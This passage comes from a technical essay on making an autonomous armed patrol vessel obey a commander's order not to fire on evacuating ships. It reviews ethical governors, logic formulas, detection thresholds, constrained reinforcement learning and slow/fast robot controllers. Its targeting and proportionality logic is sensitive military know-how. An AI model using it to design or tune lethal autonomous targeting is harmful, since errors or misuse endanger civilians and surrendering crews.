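The order can also conflict with self-defence rules. Suppose the rules of engagement (ROE) require the patrol vessel to attack any ship that fires on a nearby tanker. If an evacuating ship fires on the tanker, the ROE require an attack and the original order forbids it, so no action satisfies both. If the ROE only permit force, the contradiction disappears, but only because the prohibition then always takes priority, which the commander may not have intended.

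The commander should decide which rule takes priority. The patrol vessel has no crew, so its commander could reasonably order it to hold fire even if it would be hit. That order would be much harder to give if it put the tanker's crew at risk. A programmer could easily set the priority by accident when deciding which rule the software evaluates first.

### Encodings that people have built or proposed

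*An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (Arkin, Ulam and Duncan, 2009) describes a working prototype of a rule-checker for armed robots, developed at Georgia Tech with US Army funding. The "governor" sits between the controller and the weapons. It stores each rule as a record of its type (prohibition or obligation), its origin, a plain description, an on/off switch and a logical condition. Rules from the laws of war go into long-term memory and can be changed only with two people's permission, while rules of engagement for the current mission go into short-term memory. This division would suit the two rules in the running example. The commander's order would be a prohibition originating in the rules of engagement, with the condition "target identified AND target evacuating".

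When the controller proposes an attack, the governor works through a fixed sequence:

1. It checks whether the system has identified the target with enough certainty.
2. It checks every active prohibition, and blocks the attack if one applies.
3. It looks for an active obligation to use force, and blocks the attack if there is none.
4. It searches for a weapon and a release point that keep the expected harm to civilians acceptable, and blocks the attack if it finds none.

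The governor therefore holds fire unless a rule requires force. Prohibitions come before obligations, so in the tanker problem an order to defend the tanker would never override the order to spare evacuating ships unless somebody had written the exception into the prohibition. Like the first LTL formula, the governor works from current evidence, which it recomputes on every cycle, so if a detector's output flickered, the prohibition would switch on and off with it.

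Arkin and colleagues tested the prototype in simulation, with an uncrewed aircraft whose controller would attack any enemy it identified. In one scenario, enemy soldiers had gathered for a funeral in a cemetery inside an approved attack zone. The governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. In another, an enemy convoy had stopped between a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The governor allowed the attack after finding a release point for a 500-pound bomb that would spare both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi. The weapon data and the table of acceptable harm were hypothetical.

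These tests show that the governor applies the rules in the right order when the facts are correct. Arkin and colleagues call accurate identification of targets a "major assumption" of the research, and they assume that the perception system will attach a measure of certainty to each label. Both scenarios depend on places whose mapped locations don't change, a cemetery in one and two buildings in the other. Neither scenario tests the branch of the governor's algorithm for a target that has surrendered or been wounded, which reclassifies the target as a non-combatant and tells friendly forces to take prisoners.

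*Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems* (Brutzman, Blais and Wu, 2020), from the US Naval Postgraduate School, encodes whole missions using the Mission Execution Ontology, a structured vocabulary of missions, goals, constraints and vehicles, and the relations between them. Each phase of a mission ends in success, failure or exception, and each outcome leads to a specified next phase. An exception can be an actual or prospective breach of an ethical constraint. Before the mission, standard software checks the orders for contradictions and missing steps, and the planners then run them in a simulator.

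The logic is deliberately simple. In the 1990s the school's researchers gave an underwater vehicle called Phoenix a mission controller based on human-style reasoning, and concluded that they could not, in general, prove such a controller correct for a given mission. For its successor, Aries, they used a fixed set of states and proved missions correct by checking every possible outcome. A mission of eight phases, each run once with three possible results, has at most $3^8 = 6{,}561$ sequences of results, which a computer can easily check, whereas the images a neural network might receive are too numerous to list.

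Brutzman and colleagues applied the method to four naval scenarios of increasing difficulty:

- recovering a sailor who has fallen overboard
- finding and tracking a lifeboat beyond the horizon
- defending a merchant ship from pirates
- responding to a warship's electronic signals that an enemy is transmitting from a hospital ship.

The hospital ship case is the closest to the running example. In one version, a swarm of robots reacts directly to the signals and attacks the ship, which is a war crime. In the other, the system compares the signals with other evidence, and a person has to confirm the identification and authorise force. The robots hold fire and search for the real enemy.

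The project concludes that ethical control over long distances and times is "now possible". That claim is stronger than the evidence, because the report states that demonstrations were still needed for all the missions. The hospital ship scenario also relies on a person for the hardest part of the perception. Relying on a person can work in a mission phase lasting several minutes, but the patrol vessel would cover the 600 metres to the burning ship in about half a minute, so it would have to slow down or ask the person much earlier.

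Kwik, Zurek and van Engers, in *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, propose building a system around the targeting cycle, the six steps by which a commander moves from goals, through choosing targets and weapons, to an attack and a review of its results. Learned components such as neural networks would predict the results of each possible attack and score its military advantage, $MA$, and its incidental harm to civilians, $IH$. Explicit rules would then apply the legal tests. For example, an attack would pass the proportionality test if

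$$\frac{IH}{MA} \le p$$

where $p$ is the highest acceptable ratio. The division is sensible, because a lawyer can read the rules even if nobody can read the network. The proposal also has the system repeat its tests until the moment of attack and cancel if an assumption no longer holds, so an evacuation that began after the commander chose the target could still stop the attack.

But the law provides no value for $p$ and no unit for military advantage. People would label examples with numbers, and a network would learn to imitate them. The explicit half can also be wrong. Additional Protocol I requires an attacker who has a choice between targets offering a *similar* advantage to pick the one likely to endanger civilians least. Kwik and colleagues write this as: if the advantages are similar and $x$ causes less harm than $y$, select $x$; otherwise select $y$. Their formula applies to every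 pair of options, so when the advantages are not similar, it selects whichever option is labelled $y$, and swapping the labels reverses the choice. The legal rule doesn't apply in that case, so the "otherwise" clause should be removed. This mistake is easy to miss, and a programmer could make the same kind of mistake with an order about evacuation.

This is a position paper, so nobody has built or tested the system. Kwik and colleagues accept that some of the perception tasks it needs, such as telling combatants from civilians, may still be very difficult. They expect easier ones, such as telling military from civilian aircraft, to become feasible soon.

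### From a sensor's guess to a true-or-false value

All of these schemes need a person or a system to supply the facts. The formula treats $\text{evac}(v)$ as true or false, but a detector given a scene with smoke and small boats outputs a number such as 0.03, its estimate of the probability that the ship is evacuating. Connecting the predicate to the sensors is called grounding, and it can fail without producing any error in the logic. If the detector never recognises an evacuation, $\text{evac}(v)$ is always false, so the vessel never breaks the formula and its log shows perfect compliance.

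The simplest way to turn the number into a true-or-false value is a threshold, and the right threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose the commander judges that a wrongful strike on an evacuating ship is 99 times as costly as wrongly holding fire on a ship that is still fighting. Call the costs 99 and 1, and let $q$ be the probability that the ship is evacuating. The expected cost of firing is $99q$, because firing is a mistake only if the ship is evacuating. The expected cost of holding fire is $1-q$. Holding fire is better when

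$$99q > 1-q, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad q > \frac{1}{100}$$

The patrol vessel should hold fire whenever the probability of an evacuation exceeds 1%. At 5%, firing has an expected loss of 4.95, compared with 0.95 for holding fire. A threshold of 50%, a common default in software that sorts images into two classes, would suit a commander who considered firing on an evacuation and holding fire unnecessarily to be equally bad.

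In general, the threshold is $C_h/(C_h+C_s)$, where $C_h$ is the penalty for wrongly holding fire and $C_s$ is the penalty for a wrongful strike. Wrongly holding fire is more serious if the ship might be about to fire on the tanker. With $C_s$ at 99, raising $C_h$ from 1 to 33 moves the threshold from 1% to 25%. The priority between restraint and the defence of others therefore still depends on a number in the detector's settings, where a commander is less likely to notice it. Arkin and colleagues provide for such numbers by having planners set the governor's certainty thresholds before each mission.

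A threshold of 1% is demanding because the detector has to estimate small probabilities reliably. If evacuations are under way in 3% of the cases it scores at 0.5%, the vessel will fire when it should hold. The probability of an evacuation also depends on the circumstances. Suppose a detector misses one evacuation in ten and raises a false alarm for one fighting ship in ten. If 2% of the hostile ships it meets are evacuating, the probability of an evacuation after a report of "not evacuating" is about 0.2%, and the vessel may fire. If the ship is on fire with boats alongside, making an evacuation as likely as not before the report, the probability after the same report is 10%, and the vessel must hold. To get below 1% in that situation, with the same rate of false alarms, the detector would have to miss fewer than one evacuation in about 110.

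### Does surrender need a human judge?

Sparrow argues that recognising surrender is hard for machines because it means recognising an intention. People who surrender intend to stop fighting and put themselves in the enemy's hands, and they intend to signal this so clearly that an enemy would be negligent to miss it. The signals vary between countries and kinds of unit, and some are fake. A machine that accepted every signal would be easy to cheat, since a crew could "surrender" whenever the machine approached and start fighting again once it had left. Sparrow adds that perception was also a major obstacle, which was fair in 2015. Vision models have improved a great deal since then and can often describe what people in a picture are doing, so the perception objection is weaker now, although smoke and a deadline of a few milliseconds still make the task difficult.

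The order in the running example partly avoids the problem of intention because it protects ships that *are evacuating*, whether or not anyone aboard means to surrender. Boats in the water and people climbing down a ship's side are physical events. Sparrow also accepts that surrender is easier to recognise at sea than in a city or a jungle. Warships use flags and lights that machines can already detect fairly well, and a surrendering submarine surfaces while its crew takes to the deck or the boats. A crew could fake an evacuation, but an officer who holds fire on a faker can change the decision later, at some military disadvantage, whereas a strike on a real evacuation can't be undone.

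Others reply by questioning the standard that autonomous weapons are held to. In *Beyond the Ban*, Trabucco and Heller compare how well autonomous weapons and human soldiers can comply with the law. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) grants that the weapons have "very real limitations" but presents them as a further step towards less brutal warfare. Schmitt and Thurnher argue in *Out of the loop* that the legal question is whether the weapons comply with the norms that states have already agreed to.

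Sparrow distinguishes what soldiers achieve from what we expect of them. We expect them to make every reasonable effort to find out whether an enemy has surrendered, even though soldiers do make terrible mistakes, as the crew of the Vincennes did. A machine could do as well as soldiers do on average and still fall short of that expectation, because the average includes careless soldiers. Sparrow also considers requiring near-perfect recognition of surrender, on the grounds that surrendered people have a right not to be attacked at all, but doesn't settle which standard is right. Letendre (2020), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, holds that people, not machines, must assess and implement the laws of war, and that engineers must build in the legal requirements from the beginning. Those two demands are compatible if people choose the definitions, exceptions and thresholds and the machine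 only applies them.

Sparrow also objects to that arrangement. When a weapon searches a wide area for a long time, nobody has checked whether the particular ship it attacks has surrendered. Calculating before launch that such mistakes will be rare may not satisfy a duty owed to the people on that ship. This is a good argument against relying on the 1% rule alone, since the rule permits some strikes on evacuating ships by design. A threshold of zero wouldn't help, because a detector can almost never rule out an evacuation completely, so the vessel would almost never fire. A commander can instead shorten the time between a person's last look at the target and the attack.

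Ships could also send a signal that is easier to read. Sparrow discusses electronic "surrender beacons", which warships could plausibly carry even if irregular fighters on land could not. The machine would then receive a radio message instead of having to guess from smoke and boats. But a crew abandoning a burning ship may have lost its power or its radio room, and treating every silent ship as a legitimate target would be disastrous for them. So the machine should set $\text{evac}(v)$ to true when it receives a beacon signal, but never set it to false just because there is none.

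## How is a policy trained to take an order as an input?

A separate checker can use a formula to block forbidden shots, but a policy that never receives the order will keep proposing them. The alternative is to make the order an input to the policy and train the policy until that input changes what it does. This works well for orders that name a destination, but prohibitions are harder to teach, mostly because ordinary training runs contain little evidence about them.

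### Adding the order to the input

A partly random policy gives the probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ of taking action $a$ in situation $s$. Conditioning it on an order $g$ changes this to $\pi(a \mid s, g)$. In the simplest case, $g$ is one extra number next to the radar and camera readings, equal to 1 while "do not engage evacuating vessels" is in force and 0 otherwise. The network's weights determine how $g$ affects the rudder and the gun, and they start out random. Training gives them useful values only if the best action differs between $g = 0$ and $g = 1$.

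In reinforcement learning (RL), the policy goes through many simulated runs, called episodes, and an algorithm raises the probability of actions that led to more reward. In *goal-conditioned* RL, the trainer picks a new $g$ at the start of each episode and scores the episode by that $g$. The *value function*, which estimates how much reward is still to come from a situation, also takes the order as an input, so $V(s)$ becomes $V(s, g)$. Suppose the patrol vessel is 600 metres from the burning ship. If $g$ is "go alongside that ship", the value might be 0.9. If $g$ is "return to harbour" and the harbour is 40 kilometres away, it might be 0.3, because rewards that arrive later count for less. The algorithm compares each result with this estimate, so a poor score on a hard order doesn't make sensible actions less likely.

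The trainer also has to vary $g$ independently of the scene. If the order were in force in every training scene with smoke and in no others, a network could get a perfect score by reacting to the smoke and ignoring $g$. Running each scene twice, once with the order and once without, removes that shortcut.

### Why hindsight teaches goals better than prohibitions

Early in training, a policy almost never carries out the order $g$. If the goal is one square on a chart of 1,000 squares and the vessel wanders at random, it will finish on the right square about once in 1,000 episodes. The other 999 episodes give no reward, and the policy learns almost nothing from them.

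Hindsight relabelling, which a team at OpenAI introduced in 2017 as "hindsight experience replay", makes use of those failures. Suppose the goal was square 412 and the vessel finished on square 87. The software stores the run, makes a copy in which the goal is 87, and recalculates the reward, which is now 1. The copy demonstrates how to reach square 87, so every run provides an example of success at some goal. Because one network serves all the goals, practice at reaching square 87 also helps with square 88.

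Suppose there are 1,000 possible prohibitions and a random run has a one-in-1,000 chance of breaking each of them. On average, a run breaks one and complies with 999. The software could correctly relabel the run with any of those 999 orders. For example, the vessel did not enter a minefield or jam a distress frequency, and it did not engage an evacuating ship because there was none within 50 kilometres. But the run would have been the same under any of these orders, or under none, so it doesn't show how an order should change the vessel's behaviour.

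The useful runs are those in which the vessel was about to attack an evacuating ship and either did so or turned away. If the vessel struck an evacuating ship in an episode without the order, the software can relabel the episode by adding the order afterwards and recording a violation. But such runs are rare, and a violation shows only what the vessel should not have done.

Trainers therefore have to deliberately create situations where the easiest action breaks the order. *One Subgoal at a Time* (Guo, Işık and colleagues, 2025) did this in one of its navigation experiments by placing the forbidden zone between the robot and its destination, so that the direct route broke the rule. For the patrol vessel, the simulator might make an evacuating ship the nearest and easiest target in half of all episodes, even if crews at sea would face that situation far less often.

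### Orders as costs, and what a budget permits

Constrained RL keeps the order separate from the mission's reward. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints*, state the problem for an order $x$ as

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t C(s_t, a_t, x)\Big] \le h(x)$$

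Here $R$ is the reward and $C$ is the cost, which might be 1 when an action breaks the order and 0 otherwise. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over episodes, $\gamma$ is a discount that makes later events count for less, and $h$ is the budget. Changing the order changes $C$ but not the mission's reward.

A common way to solve this is to subtract $\alpha$ times the cost from the reward and to adjust $\alpha$ during training, raising it when the average cost is over the budget and lowering it when the average is under. The trainer then doesn't have to guess the right penalty. A very large fixed penalty may destabilise training or, as Yang and colleagues warn, produce an agent that doesn't move.

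The budget's weakness is that it limits only the average number of violations. A budget of 0.01 violations per episode allows one violation in every hundred episodes. A policy that broke the order in 1% of missions would have a 63% chance of breaking it at least once in 100 missions ($1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$).

The average can also hide complete disobedience. Suppose evacuating ships appear in 1% of the training episodes, and the policy attacks each one once. The average cost is 0.01, so the policy meets a budget of 0.01 even though it disobeyed the order every time it applied. If evacuating ships appeared in half the episodes, the same budget would allow one strike for every 50 of them. A commander should therefore ask for the rate of violations per evacuation. Setting the budget to zero helps less than it seems to, because training measures the average over a limited number of episodes,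 and a rare violation may not occur in any of them.

Discounting can make a fast controller neglect violations later in an episode. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and 200 steps a second, a violation five seconds into an episode has about 0.00004 times the weight of one at the start. A policy trained with this discount on both rewards and costs may therefore obey for only a second or two. Yang and colleagues avoided this by discounting rewards at 0.99 but leaving costs undiscounted.

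### Limits in ordinary words

Constrained RL needs a cost function, and a programmer normally has to write one for every order. Two earlier projects tried to derive the cost function from an English sentence instead. Both are outdated because they used language models far weaker than those of 2026, but later systems still use much of their structure.

Yang and colleagues built a benchmark called HazardWorld. In its grid version, an agent collects a ball, a box and a key on a 13-by-13 board while a sentence restricts where it may step. Some sentences limit the number of visits to lava, water or grass, some set a minimum distance from them, and others depend on the past, such as "Make sure you don't walk on water after walking on grass." Crowdworkers wrote the sentences, and 984 of them passed a check for the grid version. Another 2,381 were used with a simulated robot that had to avoid obstacles,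 some of them moving.

The agent has two parts. A *constraint interpreter* takes the order, written as a sentence, and the agent's view of the surrounding squares, and produces a map with a 1 on each forbidden square and a 0 elsewhere. It also estimates how many violations the order allows. A policy network receives this map along with the view. The researchers first trained the interpreter on data from random wandering, with the true violations marked, and then used its maps to identify violations while training the policy. To impose several orders at once, they added the maps together.

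Yang and colleagues tested the agent on a changed task, in which the key had become something to avoid, and with new sentences that expressed the same rules as in training. The agent earned up to 11 times as much reward as existing approaches, with up to 1.8 times fewer violations, but the researchers considered the benchmark far from solved.

Lou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Free-form Natural Language Constraints and Pre-Trained Language Models*, removed the need to mark true violations. OpenAI's chat model GPT-3.5 condensed each constraint into a short, plain statement. A smaller language model then turned this statement and a description of the agent's current situation into lists of numbers. If the two lists were similar enough, the system counted a violation and penalized the agent.

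On a random grid layout, 89.8% of the violations it reported were real, and it caught 98.0% of those that occurred. In some tasks the policy broke the rules less often than policies trained on the true costs, perhaps because the false alarms had also taught it to avoid actions that were merely risky. But on a layout filled with lava apart from one winding safe path, the policy still averaged 3.2 violations per episode, compared with 6.8 without the GPT-3.5 step.

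That is far too many for an order about lives. Scoring by similarity is also a concern, because "the vessel fires on a ship whose crew is evacuating" and "the vessel holds fire near a ship whose crew is evacuating" share most of their words and could easily get similar scores. The descriptions of the situation also came from templates filled in by software that knew what was on each square. A patrol vessel would have to get that information from its cameras.

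### Reward machines

The more recent *LLM-assisted Semantic Option Discovery for Facilitating Adaptive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) uses the language model only to pick out the forbidden objects from a sentence. From a request not to bump into plants or printers, the model extracts "plant" and "printer", and the software matches these to true-or-false statements that the simulator can check. These statements go into a *reward machine*, a small state machine that determines which reward the agent receives. Here, the machine starts in a normal state and passes on the usual reward. If the agent touches a forbidden object, the machine moves to a "broken" state, gives a penalty and ends the episode.

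Yao and colleagues tested this in a grid-world office and in the first room of the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where they added a stone and the instruction not to touch it. Violations accumulated over roughly the first 0.7 million training samples, then became rarer, and had stopped by 1.5 million. The policy learned the order by breaking it many times, which is harmless in a simulator. But the instruction affects only the reward, so a new prohibition requires more training.

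A reward machine can also have a memory, which the vessel's order needs. It could have three states:

- In the *open* state, there is no sign of an evacuation and this order imposes no penalty.
- Signs of an evacuation move the machine to the *protected* state, where it stays until an officer clears the ship.
- An attack in the protected state moves it to the *broken* state, with a penalty.

The policy's input should include the machine's current state. Otherwise, if smoke hid the boats again, the policy could not distinguish a protected ship from any other.

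### Policies that accept new formulas

Some policies can follow an LTL formula they were not trained on, provided that they were trained on its predicates. *DeepLTL*, by Jackermeier and Abate (2024), does this by breaking the formula into things to reach and things to avoid.

Suppose the patrol vessel has to reach a tanker that needs an escort, and its policy may fire on hostile ships in the way. Let $p$ be true when the vessel is alongside the tanker, and let $e$ be true when it has just attacked an evacuating ship. With $\mathbf{F}$ for "eventually", the mission and the standing order together are

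$$\mathbf{F}\,p \,\land\, \mathbf{G}\,\lnot e$$

The method then works as follows:

1. Standard software converts the formula into a Büchi automaton, a state machine that keeps track of progress. Here it has three states: under way, arrived and broken. Reaching the tanker moves it from "under way" to "arrived". An attack on an evacuating ship moves it from either of these to "broken", which it can never leave.
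2. A search finds every path through the machine that satisfies the formula. In this case there is only one, which goes from "under way" to "arrived" and stays there.
3. The software writes the path as a *reach-avoid sequence*, in which each pair gives first what to bring about and then what to avoid: $\sigma = \big((p, e), (\lnot e, e), (\lnot e, e), \dots\big)$.
4. A small network converts a shortened version of $\sigma$ into a list of numbers, and the policy receives this list as $g$. When the vessel reaches the tanker, the first pair drops out.

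If the commander withdraws the order, the formula becomes $\mathbf{F}\,p$ and $e$ disappears from the sequence. The network stays the same but receives a different input. When a formula can be satisfied in several ways, the value function estimates which sequence is most promising. For example, it may assign a higher value to the destination further from a forbidden zone.

The policy trained on random reach-avoid sequences, starting with single goals and progressing to longer sequences. It received a reward of 1 for completing a sequence and −1 for doing something it should have avoided, which also ended the episode. These rewards discourage violations but don't rule them out. Suppose a cautious course reaches the tanker in 70% of episodes and never breaks the order, while a bold course reaches it in 90% and attacks an evacuating ship in the other 10%. Ignoring discounting, the cautious course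 scores 0.70 and the bold one scores $0.90 - 0.10 = 0.80$, so training favours the bold course. A penalty larger than 2 would make the cautious course score higher here, but no fixed penalty would do so in every case.

Jackermeier and Abate tested the policy on 16 complex tasks in three simulated worlds: a grid of letters, a robot among coloured zones, and a flat plane with overlapping regions. It succeeded in 86% to 100% of episodes, depending on the task. These rates don't show whether the failed episodes broke a rule or just ran out of time, which is essential to know for a standing order.

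GenZ-LTL, a method from Guo and colleagues, counts violations separately. It gives the policy only the current subgoal, which consists of one thing to reach and a set of things to avoid. It replaces the −1 penalty with a constraint on the *worst* moment of a run. A function $h(s)$ is positive in unsafe situations, and training aims to keep its maximum over the rest of the run at or below zero wherever possible. If no safe course remains, the policy should minimize the worst violation. The algorithm achieves this only approximately, by learning a separate penalty weight for each situation, so some violations still occur.

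GenZ-LTL also simplifies the policy's sensor input. In the coloured-zone world, the robot has a separate set of distance readings for each colour. The software reduces these to two sets, one for the zone the robot must reach and one for the nearest zone it must avoid. A new order to avoid a colour then changes only which readings go into the "avoid" set, and the policy doesn't need to have learned anything about that colour.

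Guo and colleagues compared the two methods on 16 tasks that end and on six that continue indefinitely:

| Test | DeepLTL | GenZ-LTL |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that end: success | 71–97% | 93–100% |
| Tasks that end: violations | 0–12% | 0–2% |
| Continuing tasks, letter grid: violations | 4–9% | 0% |
| Continuing tasks, coloured zones: violations | 13–39% | 3–7% |

The continuing tasks are the closest to a standing order, because each includes something the agent must always avoid. They ran ten times as long as the training episodes. DeepLTL had trained only on sequences up to a certain length, whereas GenZ-LTL handles one subgoal at a time, however long the task.

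In the coloured-zone world, those long runs lasted up to 10,000 steps, or 50 seconds for a 200 Hz controller. A 3% violation rate looks low for one run, but at 3% per 50 seconds, the chance of at least one violation in an hour would be about 89%. The comparison is rough, because the robot is always near a forbidden zone, while the patrol vessel would rarely be near an evacuation.

### Several conditions at once

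In a real scene, many predicates are true at once. A ship may be hostile, on fire, partly evacuated and still shooting. With 20 predicates there are $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, possible combinations. DeepLTL treats each one as a separate item to reach or avoid, so training can't cover them all.

*Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (Giuri, Jackermeier and Abate, 2025) gives the policy short logical formulas, such as "evacuating and not firing". A network that follows the structure of the formula encodes it, so the policy can apply what it learned about each part to new combinations. In tests on a chessboard, a white king had to reach squares attacked by certain black pieces while avoiding squares attacked by others. The method succeeded in 74% to 99% of episodes on tasks that end, compared with 67% to 99% for DeepLTL. Both did worse as the number of pieces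 to avoid rose from one to five.

On one set of continuing tasks, the new method averaged 86% over five training runs that differed only in their random starting points, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. Four perfect networks and one that succeeded 30% of the time would give those figures. DeepLTL averaged 40% with a standard deviation of 49 points, which fits two networks that always succeeded and three that always failed. Good results from one trained network are weak evidence about the next, even with the same code and data, so whoever approves a retrained controller should test that particular network.

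Another approach changes the plan instead of the network. *Comp-LTL* (Bergeron, Serlin and Leahy, 2024) trains a separate policy for each basic task, then combines these policies to satisfy a new formula. It maps which policy moves the agent from one region to another and deletes any move with an ambiguous result. The basic policies follow a "minimum-violation" rule, under which an agent that can't avoid passing through other labelled regions passes through as few as possible. This rule is reasonable for a delivery robot, but a commander would probably prefer the patrol vessel to stop and ask.

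In *Select-to-Act* (Zhang, Koziak and Guo, 2026), one policy picks the most relevant sentence from a set of tips, and a second policy acts on that sentence for a fixed number of steps before the first picks again. This suits advice that is useful at one stage of a task. But a standing order would be missing from the input whenever the first policy picked another sentence, so it needs to be included at every step.

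### From coloured zones to a strait

All these experiments differ greatly from a naval conflict. Their rules mostly concern where an agent may go, and the forbidden areas usually stay still, whereas the vessel's order concerns what it may do to a ship whose status can change after the vessel has committed to an approach. The letter grids also contain no one trying to deceive the agent.

The largest gap is that the LTL experiments rely on a *labelling function* that identifies which predicates are true at every step, without error or delay. Giuri and colleagues acknowledge that this function may not be known when the input comes from cameras, and suggest learning it or using a large pre-trained model to detect events.

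Suppose a detector misses 10% of evacuating ships, and the policy attacks 2% of those that are correctly labelled. If the policy attacks every ship that the detector misses, it attacks $0.10 + 0.90 \times 0.02 = 11.8\%$ of evacuating ships. Never attacking a correctly labelled evacuating ship would reduce this only to 10%, while halving the detector's misses would reduce it to 6.9%.

A policy trained only with perfect labels may also respond badly when a label flickers or arrives two seconds late. The trainer can add such errors to the simulator, at the rates and delays measured for the real detector. Training with late labels can teach the policy to slow down before it gets close to a ship that might be evacuating, because the reward for a quick interception no longer outweighs the penalty for getting too close before the label arrives.

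## How does an order get from a slow reasoner to a fast controller?

A policy that accepts new formulas still needs somebody to define the predicates beforehand. A large vision-language model doesn't need predefined predicates, so it can take an order in wording nobody anticipated and compare it with what the camera shows. But one pass through such a model takes from about 50 milliseconds to a few seconds, and a 200 Hz controller has to produce an action every 5 milliseconds.

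Robot builders work around this by running a slow reasoner and a fast controller at the same time. The slow reasoner writes each result to memory, and the fast controller uses the newest one without waiting for the next. A commander's order can get lost between the two or go out of date.

### Helix and Helix 02

Figure, a Californian maker of humanoid robots, announced a system of this kind in 2025. Figure's *Helix* describes a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) that runs 7 to 9 times a second. The model condenses the camera image, the positions of the robot's wrists and fingers, and the verbal command into a single *latent vector*, a list of numbers with no fixed meaning in words. A policy with 80 million parameters combines that vector with a more recent camera image and controls the robot's upper body 200 times a second. If the slow model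 runs 8 times a second, the policy uses each vector for 25 actions.

Figure trained the two models together, using errors in the robot's movements to adjust both. It also added a time offset between the two models' inputs to match the delay on the real robot. Without the offset, the fast model would have trained only with vectors from the slow model that matched the current image, and would not have received late ones until it ran on the robot.

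The training labels give less reason to expect the robot to follow a prohibition. Figure showed a vision-language model clips of people operating the robots remotely and asked it what instruction would have led to the action in each clip. A clip of a robot lifting a cup might get the label "pick up the cup", but the label is unlikely to include "don't touch the glass", even if the robot also leaves a wine glass alone. Labels made this way therefore contain little about what the robot should avoid, for much the same reason as labels made by hindsight relabelling.

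Helix 02, from 2026, adds a third network at the bottom. According to Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, the 200 Hz policy now sets target positions for every joint in the body, and a 10-million-parameter network turns these into motor commands 1,000 times a second while keeping the robot balanced. The bottom network receives the state of the joints and the body's motion, but no camera images or words, so an order can reach it only by changing the joint targets. This is sensible because keeping upright has nothing to do with what the order says. The patrol vessel's equivalent would be the loop that holds the rudder at its commanded angle, and a restraint on attacking belongs above that loop.

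Figure has since released Helix 2.5. Pretraining on a new dataset raised its success rate at housework in unfamiliar homes from 9% to 56%, according to 智东西's *Figure新模型来了* (2026).

### What passes from one model to the other

Some systems pass the order down as a sentence. In Hi Robot, a high-level vision-language model steers a fast policy through language, as Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *Decoupled Asynchronous System for Humanoids (DASH)*. The patrol vessel's slow reasoner might pass down "approach the burning ship from the west and hold fire". An operator can read that order as it is sent, and an investigator can find it in the log afterwards. But if the slow reasoner leaves out "and hold fire", the fast controller will not restore that restriction, even if it follows the order it receives exactly.

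*ABot-N1* (2026), a system for navigation robots, gives its fast model a place to go. The slow model, with 4 billion parameters, writes out its reasoning and marks one or more points in the camera image. The fast model, with 2 billion parameters, then steers towards those points, using the written reasoning and fresh images. The designers argue that this makes failures easier to diagnose, because people can see bad reasoning in the text and misplaced points in the image. That is an advantage over passing a vector of numbers, but a log of the text and points shows only what the fast model received, not how much weight it gave to each part. A point is also a poor way to express restraint. The vessel may need to approach the burning ship to pick up survivors, for example, so "go there" and "don't fire" need separate channels.

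A person can supply the marks too. *Guide, Think, Act* (Ling, Lian and colleagues, 2026) lets a user place a point, a box or a path on a robot arm's camera image, at the start of a task or during it. The slow model uses the mark in its reasoning, and a fast action model works from the latest stored result. An operator could probably draw a box around the burning ship faster than they could describe it. But somebody has to notice that the system needs correcting, and the researchers left automatic requests for help to future work.

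Helix saves time by passing down a latent vector instead of sentences. *LaST0* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) passes down a series of hidden states that stand for upcoming images, three-dimensional shapes and robot positions, and refreshes them every 2, 4 or 8 steps. Its robot ran 14 times as fast as earlier systems that spell out their reasoning. But nobody can read these latent signals, so to find out whether they encode a restraint, an engineer would have to run the same scene with and without the order and see whether the actions differ.

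Other designs give the fast controller access to much more of the large model's internal work, through its *attention keys and values*. Most of these models are transformers, which break their input into tokens (pieces of text or image) and compute a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$ for each token at every layer. When the network processes another token, it compares that token's query $q$ with all the keys and mixes the values accordingly:

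$$\text{output} = \sum_i w_i v_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{q \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_j e^{q \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}$$

where $d$ is the length of the query. The software can keep the keys and values in a store called a cache, and a second, smaller network can send its own queries to them. In *ZimaBlue* (2026), a robot's fast branch with half a billion parameters uses the cache of a 5-billion-parameter model in this way and completes a control cycle in 33 milliseconds.

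If the cache includes the tokens of the order, the fast controller can use them directly instead of relying on a summary. But it may still ignore them, with their weights $w_i$ staying close to zero, if nothing in training made the words of a prohibition matter.

The driving system in *SWIFT* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shares keys and values between its slow model and fast planner, but sends the navigation goal and the car's speed straight to the planner. The planner can therefore receive a new destination without waiting for the slow model, whose information about the scene was 1.0 to 1.9 seconds old in one set of tests. A commander's order could also go straight to the fast controller if the controller had trained on it. The slow reasoner would then be needed only for orders in unfamiliar wording.

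### One driving system, step by step

In *Think at 5 Hz, Act at 20 Hz*, Li, Gong and colleagues (2026) measured how long each stage of such a system takes. They started from LMDrive, an open-source agent that follows written navigation instructions in the driving simulator CARLA. At each step, LMDrive reprocesses the instruction and everything it has seen, which takes about 89 milliseconds with 40 frames of history. The simulator advances in 50-millisecond ticks, so LMDrive runs on every second tick and repeats its previous command in between.

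The new system keeps LMDrive's 7-billion-parameter language model frozen, meaning that training doesn't change it, and adds an "action expert" with 337 million parameters. It works as follows:

1. On every tick, a perception network turns the camera and lidar data into four tokens, in about 25 milliseconds.
2. On every fourth tick, or five times a second, the large model processes the four newest tokens and adds their keys and values to its cache. This takes about 21 milliseconds.
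3. On every tick, the action expert consults the cache and the current frame, and produces five waypoints for the car to follow. This takes about 7.5 milliseconds. A conventional controller turns the waypoints into steering, throttle and braking.
4. When the instruction changes, or when a notice such as a red-light warning arrives, the system discards the cache and rebuilds it. The median rebuild took 11 milliseconds.

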